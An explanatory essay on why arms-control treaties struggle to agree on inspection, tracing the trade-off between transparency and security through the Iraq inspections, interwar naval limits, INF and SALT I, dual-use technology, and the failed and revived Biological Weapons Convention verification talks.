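The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon, because inspectors need more access to find something small, quick to make or similar to a civilian product. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing uranium and plutonium for bombs with a ban on turning them into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are few and large. But a state could make bombs at any of its military bases and pass off the work as testing of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would have to visit many places that hold other secrets.

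The amount of monitoring an agreement needs also depends on how many weapons it permits. A complete ban is simpler to check than a limit, but a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban.

How much a state risks by admitting inspectors also depends on its politics. Inspectors learn little new in a country with a free press and privately owned factories, but a government that hides the state of its economy, its corruption and quarrels in its army has more to lose. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reflects these differences. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but Iran did not give inspectors easy access to military bases, where they might have collected targeting information. Critics who wanted perfect transparency may have been asking for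 a deal Iran could not safely accept.

### Iraq and the UN inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to oversee Iraq's disarmament alongside the IAEA. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing the inspectors, which senior American officials took to mean that it was hiding weapons.

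Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect himself. The United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes and also ran his bodyguard. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places like these. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Many people believe he kept his weapons capabilities ambiguous to deter Iran, but Koblentz found no evidence of this.

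The United States' own intelligence was not enough either. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. By 2002, the American belief that the programmes continued was based almost entirely on presumption, because analysts did not expect to find direct evidence when Iraq was so good at hiding it.

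An international body is supposed to ease the trade-off by reporting whether a state complies and keeping everything else confidential. Iraq learned from the infiltration of UNSCOM that it could not count on that confidentiality.

The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are good evidence of Saddam's motives, but the evidence is weaker for Coe and Vaynman's further claim that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, to show that inspectors could have settled whether Iraq had disarmed. But the team worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Iraq had also readmitted UN inspectors in late 2002, with the right to enter the palaces, and the United States invaded a few months later. Saddam's removal had been official US policy since 1998, so proof of disarmament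 might not have been enough. If so, the United States could not credibly promise to leave a disarmed Iraq alone, and openness to inspectors did not cause that problem.

### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the size and number of large warships. Governments discussed similar limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each side could see without the other's help. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers would notice it. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. A small excess in tonnage might go undetected, but it would not matter much.

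Armies and aircraft were harder to monitor. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers. (Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later examined dual-use technology more generally.) Inspection could have helped, since British and French officials thought Allied supervision of German disarmament after 1919 had worked. But Britain did not want inspectors to discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

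This comparison is some of the best evidence for the theory. The same governments discussed ships, armies and aircraft in the same years, so a general dislike of arms control can't explain why they limited only ships. Coe and Vaynman also consider whether governments limited ships because they saw them as offensive, but find that those governments never agreed on which weapons were offensive.

The British case fits the model imperfectly, though. In the model, A might use what it learns to gain an advantage over B in a conflict. Britain was more worried that France would see British weakness and stop trusting Britain's promise in the 1925 Locarno Treaty to help defend France against Germany. Inspection would have damaged British security by weakening an alliance.

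### Two rounds of INF talks

American officials understood the trade-off early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal things but would also expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union generally refused inspection on its own territory but accepted it under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where it posed no threat to Soviet military secrets, which suggests that the Soviets did not object to inspection as such. According to a 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, their main worry was that inspectors would find targets, although they also objected to any independent authority on Soviet soil.

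The missiles that the INF Treaty later banned were small and mobile, so satellites could not monitor them well enough. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused because it thought the inspectors would study its other weapons. American officials later realised that they could not accept the proposal either, since it would let Soviet inspectors look for stealth technology and radar secrets in American plants. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections at all.

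The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced the arrangement at Votkinsk. In late 1983, the Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor a factory's exits. The resulting scanner could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing much else. In the model's terms, the two sides found a way to add detection with a much smaller s.

The Soviet Union also came to accept inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, warned that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions there were. The political members outvoted him. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that much of the opposition to inspection was meant to hide such failings. In 1987 the Soviet side offered to let inspectors inside missile factories, which was more than the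 Americans wanted, though part of the offer may have been a bluff.

The American side fits the theory well, because negotiators changed the inspections and reduced the risk. Soviet secrets had changed little, but Mikhail Gorbachev and his allies cared less about them than the generals did. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a new judgement that the trade-off was mild, but it could also be described as politicians overruling their generals. If a trade-off counts as severe whenever leaders think it is, and historians infer what leaders thought from whether they signed, the theory can explain any outcome. Coe and Vaynman reduce this problem by using internal documents, but for Soviet thinking they also rely on memoirs that officials wrote after they knew how the talks had ended.

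### The Freeze and SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the numbers of strategic missiles and bombers, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately concluded that inspection of some plants would not be in their own interest either. SALT I, signed in 1972, needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to spy satellites, which made a deal possible without opening sites to the other side. The treaty limited launchers, which satellites could see, instead of missiles.

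Of the four comparisons, this one gives the theory the least support. American spy satellites had been flying since 1960, so if satellites made the difference, it must have been through better coverage and greater confidence in the pictures. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the Soviet Union had another reason to reject the Freeze, which would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority. Satellites are a better explanation for SALT I's limits on launchers than for the Soviet Union's readiness to sign.

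### What domestic politics explains

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, but the figure doesn't show how much a deal would have saved or how often governments wanted one. According to a 1988 study that Coe and Vaynman cite, American officials sometimes proposed inspections that they would not have considered safe for the United States, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. A Soviet refusal of such an offer doesn't show that the trade-off prevented a deal the United States wanted.

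Domestic opponents have blocked some treaties, but Coe and Vaynman argue that opposition at home matters only because the trade-off is usually severe. If inspection were harmless, a government could ask for as much of it as its most suspicious senators wanted, and the other side would have no reason to refuse. This argument applies to opponents who worry about cheating, but not to those who dislike the limits themselves. In *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher argues that Americans who reject any constraint on national power have deliberately worn down the expertise and political support that arms control needs. She adds that experts help these opponents by assuming that only terms unacceptable to other states could win enough support at home.

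Coe and Vaynman's argument has trouble explaining the CTBT. Its sensors record tremors, sounds and radioactive particles from far away and reveal few unrelated secrets, yet improvements in monitoring have not led the United States to ratify the treaty. Coe and Vaynman could answer that the sensors may miss the very small tests that worry the sceptics, but this would not explain why some opponents objected to giving up American tests.

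Governments may also want different things from a treaty. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, writes that analysts often talk past each other because they disagree about what causes war, and so about what arms control is for. Coe and Vaynman credit him with showing that the United States favoured limits on weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. They answer that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. In their model, such a government could compensate the weaker side by offering it a larger share of whatever is in dispute. Real negotiators can rarely make such offers, and without one a rival has little reason to sign a treaty that keeps it behind.

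The trade-off is a real obstacle, and the interwar talks and the first INF round suggest that it can be decisive, but they do not show that it is generally the main obstacle.

### New ways of watching

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that whether better sensors make agreements easier depends on three things: whether a state can use the technology without the other's permission, whether it can prove that it collects only what the treaty allows, and whether the technology also makes hiding easier.

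She calls the ability to give such proof "demonstrable control". A mounted camera has a fixed view and a known resolution. The host knows what a human inspector's eyes can see, but can't stop the inspector from looking around or check what he or she remembers. The scanner at Votkinsk provided more control, though the Soviet side later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

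Vaynman is most hopeful about small satellites. Nearly 1,000 satellites weighing 10 kilograms or less were in orbit by April 2021, most of them owned by companies and universities. They work without the other state's consent and create no new danger for that state, since it is already under observation. A government can also publish commercial pictures of a violation without revealing what its own spy satellites can do. But a cheater who knows what the satellites can see can design better decoys.

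Drones can also help a state monitor on its own, but they are less suitable for agreed inspections. A drone can easily leave its agreed route, and to prove that it won't, its owner might have to reveal how it works. Even crewed flights raised similar suspicions under the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over each other's territory with agreed sensors. The United States left the treaty in 2020 after critics claimed that Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure.

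Artificial intelligence can sort satellite pictures faster than human analysts, which helps a state that monitors from outside. Vaynman expects it to make agreement on monitoring inside a country harder, because the host can't tell what an adversary's software might deduce from data that look harmless. She also fears that states will use AI to fool image-recognition systems or forge pictures. Her examples of fooled systems come from the technology of the time, but her worry about deduction applies to later systems too, because better analysis lets an adversary learn more from a photograph that the treaty allows.

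Vaynman's verdict on 3D printing is mixed. The technology could help a state make banned parts in a small workshop, but a factory's digital records could also show inspectors exactly what it had printed.

Her assessment consists of cautious predictions. She suggests treaties may keep using cameras and human inspectors because everyone knows what they can see. She also recommends that rivals develop new inspection tools together, since neither is likely to trust a tool the other built alone.

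### Political change as an opening

The model does little to explain when rivals will agree. In the model, if monitoring is good enough, trust is unnecessary and the other side's intentions do not matter. Vaynman gives intentions a larger role in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a book based on about 225 agreements since 1713. She argues that political upheaval in a rival state, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes arms control more likely because it leaves others unsure what that state now wants.

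This uncertainty can lead to agreement in two ways. States that previously trusted each other without a treaty may hedge by signing one with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that previously expected each other to cheat may risk signing a treaty, but only with intrusive monitoring.

An example with invented numbers shows how the second path works. Suppose a treaty is worth 1 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 3 with weak monitoring, but only 0.5 with strong monitoring because it can react sooner. If the state sees a 10 per cent chance that the rival will comply, even the strongly monitored treaty is worth 0.1 − 0.45, or −0.35. If a change of leadership raises that chance to 50 per cent, the same treaty is worth 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.25. With weak monitoring it would be worth 0.5 − 1.5, or −1. Strong monitoring can therefore make the treaty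 worthwhile once the state is less sure that its rival will cheat, even if it still does not trust the new leader.

Vaynman describes a September 1987 meeting in Miami where President Reagan's advisers argued over how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been asking similar questions about Reagan, who was losing popularity after the Iran–Contra scandal and whose party had lost ground in the 1986 elections. She thinks these doubts probably helped the two sides reach the INF Treaty.

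The book keeps the earlier theory's claim that monitoring can expose a state's weaknesses, and counts this among the drawbacks of a treaty. It refines the theory by explaining why states accept those drawbacks at some times and not at others. But it also offers a rival account of the INF Treaty, in which Gorbachev's rise could have brought agreement closer even without safer inspections. We can't tell from the treaty which mattered more, because the new leader and the new inspections arrived in the same round of talks.

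## Dual-use technology and the failed protocol on biological weapons

The inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for a missile stage of known length and diameter. Inspectors at a biological plant would have nothing comparable to measure, because a fermenter, the tank in which a factory grows microbes, can make either vaccine or anthrax. Its owner may be able to switch from one to the other without rebuilding the plant.

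The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) also makes legality depend on purpose. As CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, a state may hold biological materials and technology only for a permitted purpose, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Analysts call this the general purpose criterion. It lets the ban cover undiscovered pathogens, but an inspector who finds a dangerous culture still has to work out what its owner wants it for.

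Many people conclude that verification is impracticable for such weapons. If forbidden work looks like permitted work, inspectors can't tell them apart by looking at the equipment, so they need records, samples and interviews at a large number of sites, most of which do no forbidden work. States refuse that much access because it is expensive and exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. Some critics go further and argue that even unlimited access would fail, because a laboratory could satisfy every inspector and still be working on a weapon. The United States made both arguments in 2001, when it rejected a protocol that would have added inspections to the BWC.

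### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why states manage to control some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) replace the single idea of dual use with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on the technology's size and other physical features, whether the military and civilian versions are developed differently, how governments deploy them, and how fast a state could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap.

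The two variables affect different sides of the transparency-security trade-off. When a technology is hard to distinguish, states need more monitoring to catch a violation. When it is highly integrated, each inspection does the host more harm. An inspector checking a drone factory for banned armed drones might learn about weaknesses in other drones, see unrelated equipment nearby, work out how much the country could produce in a war, and pick up trade secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, low distinguishability increases the amount of detection inspectors must add, and high integration increases s, the military harm to the host from each unit of that detection.

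Vaynman and Volpe derive a prediction for each combination:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, with few obstacles to monitoring. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict where and when inspectors may go. Example: warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects. States accept intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities. Example: nuclear technology | A "dead zone" in which agreements fail. Examples: biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970, drones, cyber weapons |

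Long-range missiles changed category as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962, American intelligence had located the main Soviet space facilities but reported that the space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military one. When the United States proposed its missile freeze in 1964, it therefore wanted to inspect civilian launch sites as well as military ones, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and still lifted off from well-known sites, while military missiles sat in underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts could easily tell the two apart, and at the SALT talks the United States stopped asking for inspections.

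This helps with a weakness in Coe and Vaynman's account of SALT I. The agreement, signed in 1972, relied on satellites that had been flying since 1960. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets in the photographs had changed, independently of any improvement in the cameras. Their argument doesn't rule out the other explanation, that the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers by 1972, and they acknowledge that technology is only one influence among several.

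Civilian and military nuclear technology are as hard to tell apart as civilian and military rockets were in the early years, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, and governments usually keep it separate from everything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the International Atomic Energy Agency would spy on their nuclear industry, but they raised no concerns about their defences. They also saw an advantage in inspection, because proof that they were not building a bomb would give Moscow less reason to attack.

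Biotechnology has neither advantage. The organisms are microscopic, peaceful and hostile work use the same equipment, and the industry supplies many parts of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe say biotechnology entered the dead zone in 1953, with the revolution in molecular biology. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had avoided the problem by banning only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, because other states can observe their use.

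They tested the theory on 24 military technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone, and only biotechnology produced a treaty, the BWC. Satellites show the mechanism best. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as such a weapon, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections could disclose too much. It had other reasons to dislike a ban, but the Carter administration, which wanted one, had run into the same difficulty.

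The BWC is a less convincing case. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because a treaty without working verification is flawed. But a prediction is hard to disprove if both a failed negotiation and a signed treaty can support it. The theory seems better at predicting whether states will agree on inspections than whether they will agree on a ban.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory also has trouble with chemical weapons. They describe both chemical and biological weapons as specialised weapons whose civilian counterparts are everywhere. Yet they place biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology among the cases with few uses, on the ground that the weapons had a narrow military role. Integration therefore cannot explain why chemical plants have international inspectors and biological plants have none. The American negotiator at the protocol talks gave a better explanation,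 that inspectors can find and count the chemical plants that matter.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too, because only the inner workings of a system would show what it is for, and states will not want to disclose them. They suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess, although other states could then react only after the damage was done. Their forecast is about AI systems, and their list of technologies leaves out components such as microprocessors.

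### Six and a half years of negotiation

The attempt to add verification to the BWC began with a study by government experts. A special conference of the treaty's members discussed the study in 1994. According to a paper from the BWC Special Conference (1994), members generally thought the study was a good basis for promoting and demonstrating compliance. The experts had left some basic technical questions open, including which organisms a verification system should cover and in what quantities. The conference set up an Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to negotiate the details.

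The group negotiated from 1995 to 2001. At first it worked from papers on separate subjects, in which square brackets marked the disputed words. The group's March 1997 report (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997) shows how little the members had settled after two years. One sentence would have required each state to submit a declaration within 60 days of the protocol's entry into force. The whole sentence was in brackets, with further brackets around the number 60, the organisation that would receive the declaration, and the word "verification" in the protocol's description.

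In 1997 the group also moved to what diplomats call a rolling text, a single draft that keeps disputed words in brackets until everyone accepts them. By 2001 it had reached 343 pages. The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a "composite text" of 218 pages in which he proposed a compromise on each disputed point. It combined several measures:

- Each state would declare certain facilities, including some of its work on defence against biological weapons and some work with listed organisms.
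- A new international organisation would pay "transparency visits" to a random selection of the declared sites.
- Members could ask for an investigation if they suspected a violation, under voting rules that they had fought over for years.
- The host of a visit could protect information that had nothing to do with the treaty.
- Members would cooperate on the peaceful uses of biology.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Ambassador Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that no amendment would change this. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his speech in full. Three British academics, Graham Pearson, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims, soon responded with *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), whose subtitle calls the decision a huge mistake based on illusions.

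### Whether it would have improved verification

Mahley first argued that no list of the facilities relevant to the treaty could be complete or stay accurate. The United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands, and they opened, closed and moved all the time. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) did not have this problem. For economic reasons, only a limited number of plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and because these ingredients are toxic and corrosive, the plants need equipment that inspectors can recognise. The CWC could therefore require states to declare all such plants, and an undeclared one would arouse suspicion once found. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, so finding an undeclared one would prove nothing.

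He added that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

Pearson, Dando and Sims replied that the United States had judged the protocol by a standard it was never meant to meet. The declarations were supposed to cover the facilities of greatest concern, not every laboratory, and the measures were supposed to work together. This answers the point about numbers, because a treaty can be useful without a complete list as long as the list contains the places where a violation would be most dangerous.

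It is a weaker answer to the claim that inspection reveals nothing. Mahley described the conclusions of the American analysis but not the evidence for them, such as trial inspections of real plants. He also partly contradicted himself later in the speech, when he called the ability to examine suspicious outbreaks of disease important for any protocol and objected to other countries' attempts to restrict it. The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk were such an outbreak. His argument is therefore stronger against routine visits than against investigations.

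### Whether it would have deterred violators

Mahley called the system of visits "twice-removed randomness" because states would declare an almost random selection of the relevant facilities, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. Most visits would be in countries with large biological industries, which he thought were the least likely to build weapons.

Some invented numbers show the force of this. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 500 of them and receives ten visits a year, and that a visit to a guilty facility has an even chance of exposing it. If the weapons programme is equally likely to be at any of the 10,000, the yearly chance of detection is

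p = 500/10,000 × 10/500 × 1/2 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. In the first example of the deterrence condition, p had to be above 0.30. A government that chose the site carefully would also put it among the 9,500 undeclared facilities and face no visits at all.

The calculation leaves out investigations, which is why Pearson, Dando and Sims wanted to judge the protocol as a whole. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a defector, a satellite picture or an outbreak leads other states to the site, and an investigation then has an even chance of exposing the programme. p is then 0.20, still below 0.30 but 400 times as high as before. Almost all the deterrence would come from investigations and the intelligence that prompts them.

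Declarations could help with this. A secret plant producing anthrax in bulk would probably have met the protocol's conditions for declaration, because anthrax would be on any likely list of dangerous organisms. Its owner would have had to declare the plant and accept visits, or omit it and risk being caught in a clear breach. Mahley's point about undeclared plants holds for an ordinary brewery or vaccine factory, which the protocol might not require a state to declare, but it is weaker for a programme on the Soviet scale.

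Mahley was probably right that visits alone would have deterred almost no one. Whether the whole protocol would have done better depends on how easily members could have started an investigation and how quickly inspectors could have reached the site. Speed matters because a laboratory can destroy a culture much faster than a factory can hide a missile.

### Whether it would have endangered secrets

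The United States had the largest biological defence programme any participant had described, and Mahley said it therefore had the most to lose. Detailed declarations could show an enemy which attacks American defences could not stop. Looser rules would protect the programme but would also let a violator hide weapons research in facilities it did not have to declare. He saw no acceptable balance between protecting the programme and exposing violators.

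He had a similar worry about confidential business information, which companies keep from competitors because it is commercially valuable. In biotechnology, this information can look harmless. A plant's total capacity reveals the size of the market its owner expects, and the arrangement of the equipment may be what makes production efficient. Companies would have to cover up a lot during a visit, and inspectors might still guess what was underneath. Covering up so much would also make a company look as if it had something to hide. Rivals could then make accusations that it could refute only by revealing its secrets, and by then its reputation would already have suffered.

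Pearson, Dando and Sims pointed to the text's provisions for managed access. The United States had also already accepted international inspection of its chemical industry under the CWC. This shows that private companies can tolerate inspections, but it does not fully answer Mahley's objection that biological companies have more kinds of secrets and that inspectors would learn less in return. Other delegations thought the text protected companies too much. Mahley quoted one that wanted every reference to confidential proprietary information deleted, arguing that only a few advanced countries cared about it.

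Vaynman and Volpe's variables explain how inspectors could learn a great deal about a company's business but nothing about weapons. A competitor may be able to work out from a plant's layout how the owner saves money, even if an inspector can't learn from it what the owner intends. It is harder to say how often this would happen under the chairman's text, and neither side could point to experience of a working system.

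### The mandate of 1994

Kenneth Ward, who later became the American ambassador to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argued in *The BWC Protocol: Mandate for Failure* (2004) that the talks were in trouble from the start because their 1994 mandate was flawed.

A good deal of evidence supports this. The members told the group to write a legally binding agreement before they knew which organisms and quantities it should cover, or whether inspectors could recognise a violation. They also asked the group to promote compliance, consider definitions of the treaty's terms, and carry out Article X of the BWC, which promises members cooperation in peaceful biology. By 2001 some delegations wanted trade and technology in return for accepting inspections, and one wanted members to abolish their separate export controls once the protocol was in force. Mahley replied that the BWC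 was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty".

Ward's account explains why the negotiations were long and confused better than it explains why the United States rejected a result that others were ready to accept. Other governments had worked under the same mandate, and Mahley acknowledged that several of them thought the chairman's text imperfect but good enough. The United States had also joined in the 1994 decision, although by Mahley's account it had expressed doubts since the first negotiating sessions in 1995. A narrower mandate might have produced a clearer text, but states that cared mainly about technology would have had less reason to agree to it.

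### Confidence in place of proof

Even if no inspection can prove that a state has no biological weapons programme, a verification system can still aim to gather evidence over the years about whether the state is complying. Each satisfactory declaration or visit can slightly raise confidence in its compliance, and each unexplained gap can lower it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows when this works. Let v be the chance that a state is violating the treaty, h the chance that an honest state passes a check, and c the chance that a cheating one does. After the state passes n independent checks, the chance that it is violating the treaty is

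vcⁿ / [vcⁿ + (1 − v)hⁿ]

Suppose v is 0.10, h is 0.95 and c is 0.70. One clean check lowers the chance of a violation from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent, and five lower it to 2.4 per cent, so repeated checks are useful even though each is weak evidence. But if a cheater passes as often as an honest state, c equals h and the chance stays at 10 per cent no matter how many checks there are.

Mahley was in effect saying that c was close to h for routine visits. The formula also assumes that each check gives a violator a new chance to slip up. A government that keeps its weapons work at an undeclared site could pass every visit to its declared sites, and states that counted those clean results would have the false confidence DeSutter warned about. Such a system needs different kinds of evidence, such as trade records, scientific publications, visits and investigations, so that the same trick doesn't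 defeat all of them.

BWC members exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on laboratories, outbreaks and related matters. CBW Events (2025) counted 117 reports by December 2025, a record for the sixth year in a row. Fewer than two thirds of the members had reported, given that CBW Events (2022) had already put the membership at 184. Nobody checks the reports on site, so they mostly show which governments are willing to report.

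### The working group since 2022

After the American rejection, the members did not negotiate on verification again for two decades. The United States itself reopened the matter in 2021 by proposing a new working group, which the 2022 review conference created. The group is meant to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty under seven headings, including compliance and verification as well as international cooperation under Article X. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a result. The 2022 conference did not withdraw the 1994 mandate, which formally still exists.

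The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chairman circulated in October, proposed another working group to develop a verification system. That group would consider compulsory declarations, inspections on and off site, quick investigations of alleged violations, and perhaps a permanent organisation. The measures should build confidence in compliance, detect and deter violations, and provide "credible evidence" without harming national security or intellectual property. The draft also encouraged states to try out inspection methods with industry and report the results. These trials could provide some of the evidence that both sides lacked in 2001.

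The conference had hoped for a final report by the end of 2025. CBW Events (2025) reported that the December session ended without one, after reaching page 21 of a 29-page draft. At an extra session in February 2026, delegations confirmed that they all accepted the idea of a further group on verification, but two old disputes came back. Some delegations said that no verification system could work unless it was legally binding, while others wanted to keep voluntary measures as an option too. The United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them or convert them to peaceful use. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some of them wanted it to cover Article X's promise of cooperation.

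CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that early in the August session, delegations objected in the plenary to passages they had accepted in informal talks, and the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". Iran and Russia had been the main objectors in earlier sessions. But on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, the group accepted a Dutch compromise on what the future talks would cover. The compromise follows the wording of Article I, with separate points on prohibited activities, on organisms and toxins and their quantities, and on equipment and means of delivery.

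By the end of that session, the members had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the report may be further from completion than it looks. Members can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if they don't agree on the whole, and the chairman had put off some of the hardest subjects, including trade sanctions and the role of consensus in the bodies the report would create. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could collapse.

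The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026), so in early December the group still has no final report. If it adopts a report, the 2027 review conference will have to approve the new group on verification. Under the October 2025 draft, that group would normally report to the following review conference, due in 2032.

Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would serve better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports for CBW Events, thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious choice. Its members could improve the investigation of suspected attacks without also bargaining over Article X. But the treaty bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would not cover a secret programme like the Soviet one until somebody used the weapons.

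## What sets off an inspection, and who may stop it

Negotiators have to agree in advance on what triggers an inspection, and they have three options. A site can cross a threshold, which obliges the state to declare it and accept routine visits there. A sensor can record something suspicious, such as a tremor that might be an underground explosion. Or one member can accuse another.

Each kind of trigger has a different weakness. A threshold applies to every state, so an inspection doesn't single anyone out, but a violator can leave a secret plant off its list. Sensor readings aren't politically motivated, but sensors record earthquakes as well as bombs. A state that accuses another can use information from spies and defectors, but it may just want to embarrass a rival or look around its factories.

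Treaties often combine different triggers for an inspection. Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (CTBTO, 2023), a sensor reading can't start an inspection by itself. A member has to request one and base the request on data from the treaty's sensors, information from its own national technical means, or both. A defector's word, which exposed the Soviet biological programme, would not be enough on its own. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a commentary on the treaty, the drafters also intended the sensors' worldwide coverage to deter states from trying to evade the ban.

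The rules for chemical weapons are looser. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* requires an accuser to supply all appropriate information behind its concern, but does not limit what kind it can be.

### Which laboratories to declare

The negotiators of the failed BWC protocol spent years on thresholds. Graham Pearson, an academic who later criticised the American rejection of the protocol, set out the problem in a briefing paper, *Discriminating Triggers for Mandatory Declarations* (1997). The paper separates the trigger, which determines whether a state must declare a site, from the information the declaration must contain. The draft protocol of July 1997 listed eleven possible triggers, including vaccine production, work on defence against biological weapons, high-containment laboratories and work with listed pathogens. All but two were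 at least partly in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed.

Several governments surveyed their own laboratories to see how many sites each trigger would catch.

| Trigger used alone | Canada | United Kingdom | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with listed pathogens or toxins | About 750 | 90 | 44 |
| Genetic modification | 600–700 | 170 | 21 |
| Production of microbes | 30 | Over 170 | 55 |
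| Military or defence-related work | 20 | Not reported | 1 |

Canada reported more than eight times as many sites working with listed pathogens as Britain did. Canada's biological industry was not eight times the size of Britain's, so the two surveys probably used different questions or covered different kinds of laboratory, and the counts are at best a rough guide.

Pearson concluded that most of these triggers would cover too many sites if used alone. He wanted each country to declare tens of sites instead of hundreds, because no government could be sure that a list of hundreds of its own sites was complete. He thought two triggers could be used alone, one for military work and one for maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. The others would apply only in combination. A brewery grows microbes and a hospital laboratory may hold a listed pathogen, but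 a site that does both is more relevant to the treaty. In the Netherlands, the combination of production and listed pathogens covered only six sites. Italy would have declared 40 sites under a set of seven triggers, five of them combinations.

The Nordic survey suggests that careful wording can have the same effect. It found 50 sites in five countries, and a single trigger applied to 49 of them. That trigger covered work with listed pathogens and genetic modification that changes how harmful a microbe is, but not laboratories that only diagnose disease.

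Combined triggers also make evasion easier. A government could keep its pathogens in one building and its fermenters in another, or choose a pathogen that is not on the list. Pearson recognised part of this problem and called for more work on plants that handle no listed pathogens but have good containment, because their owners could convert them quite quickly. All the surveys came from rich countries, and he urged Russia, the United States and several developing countries to run their own. Mahley's much larger figure for American facilities, given four years later, included every site that might matter, not just those that would meet a combined trigger.

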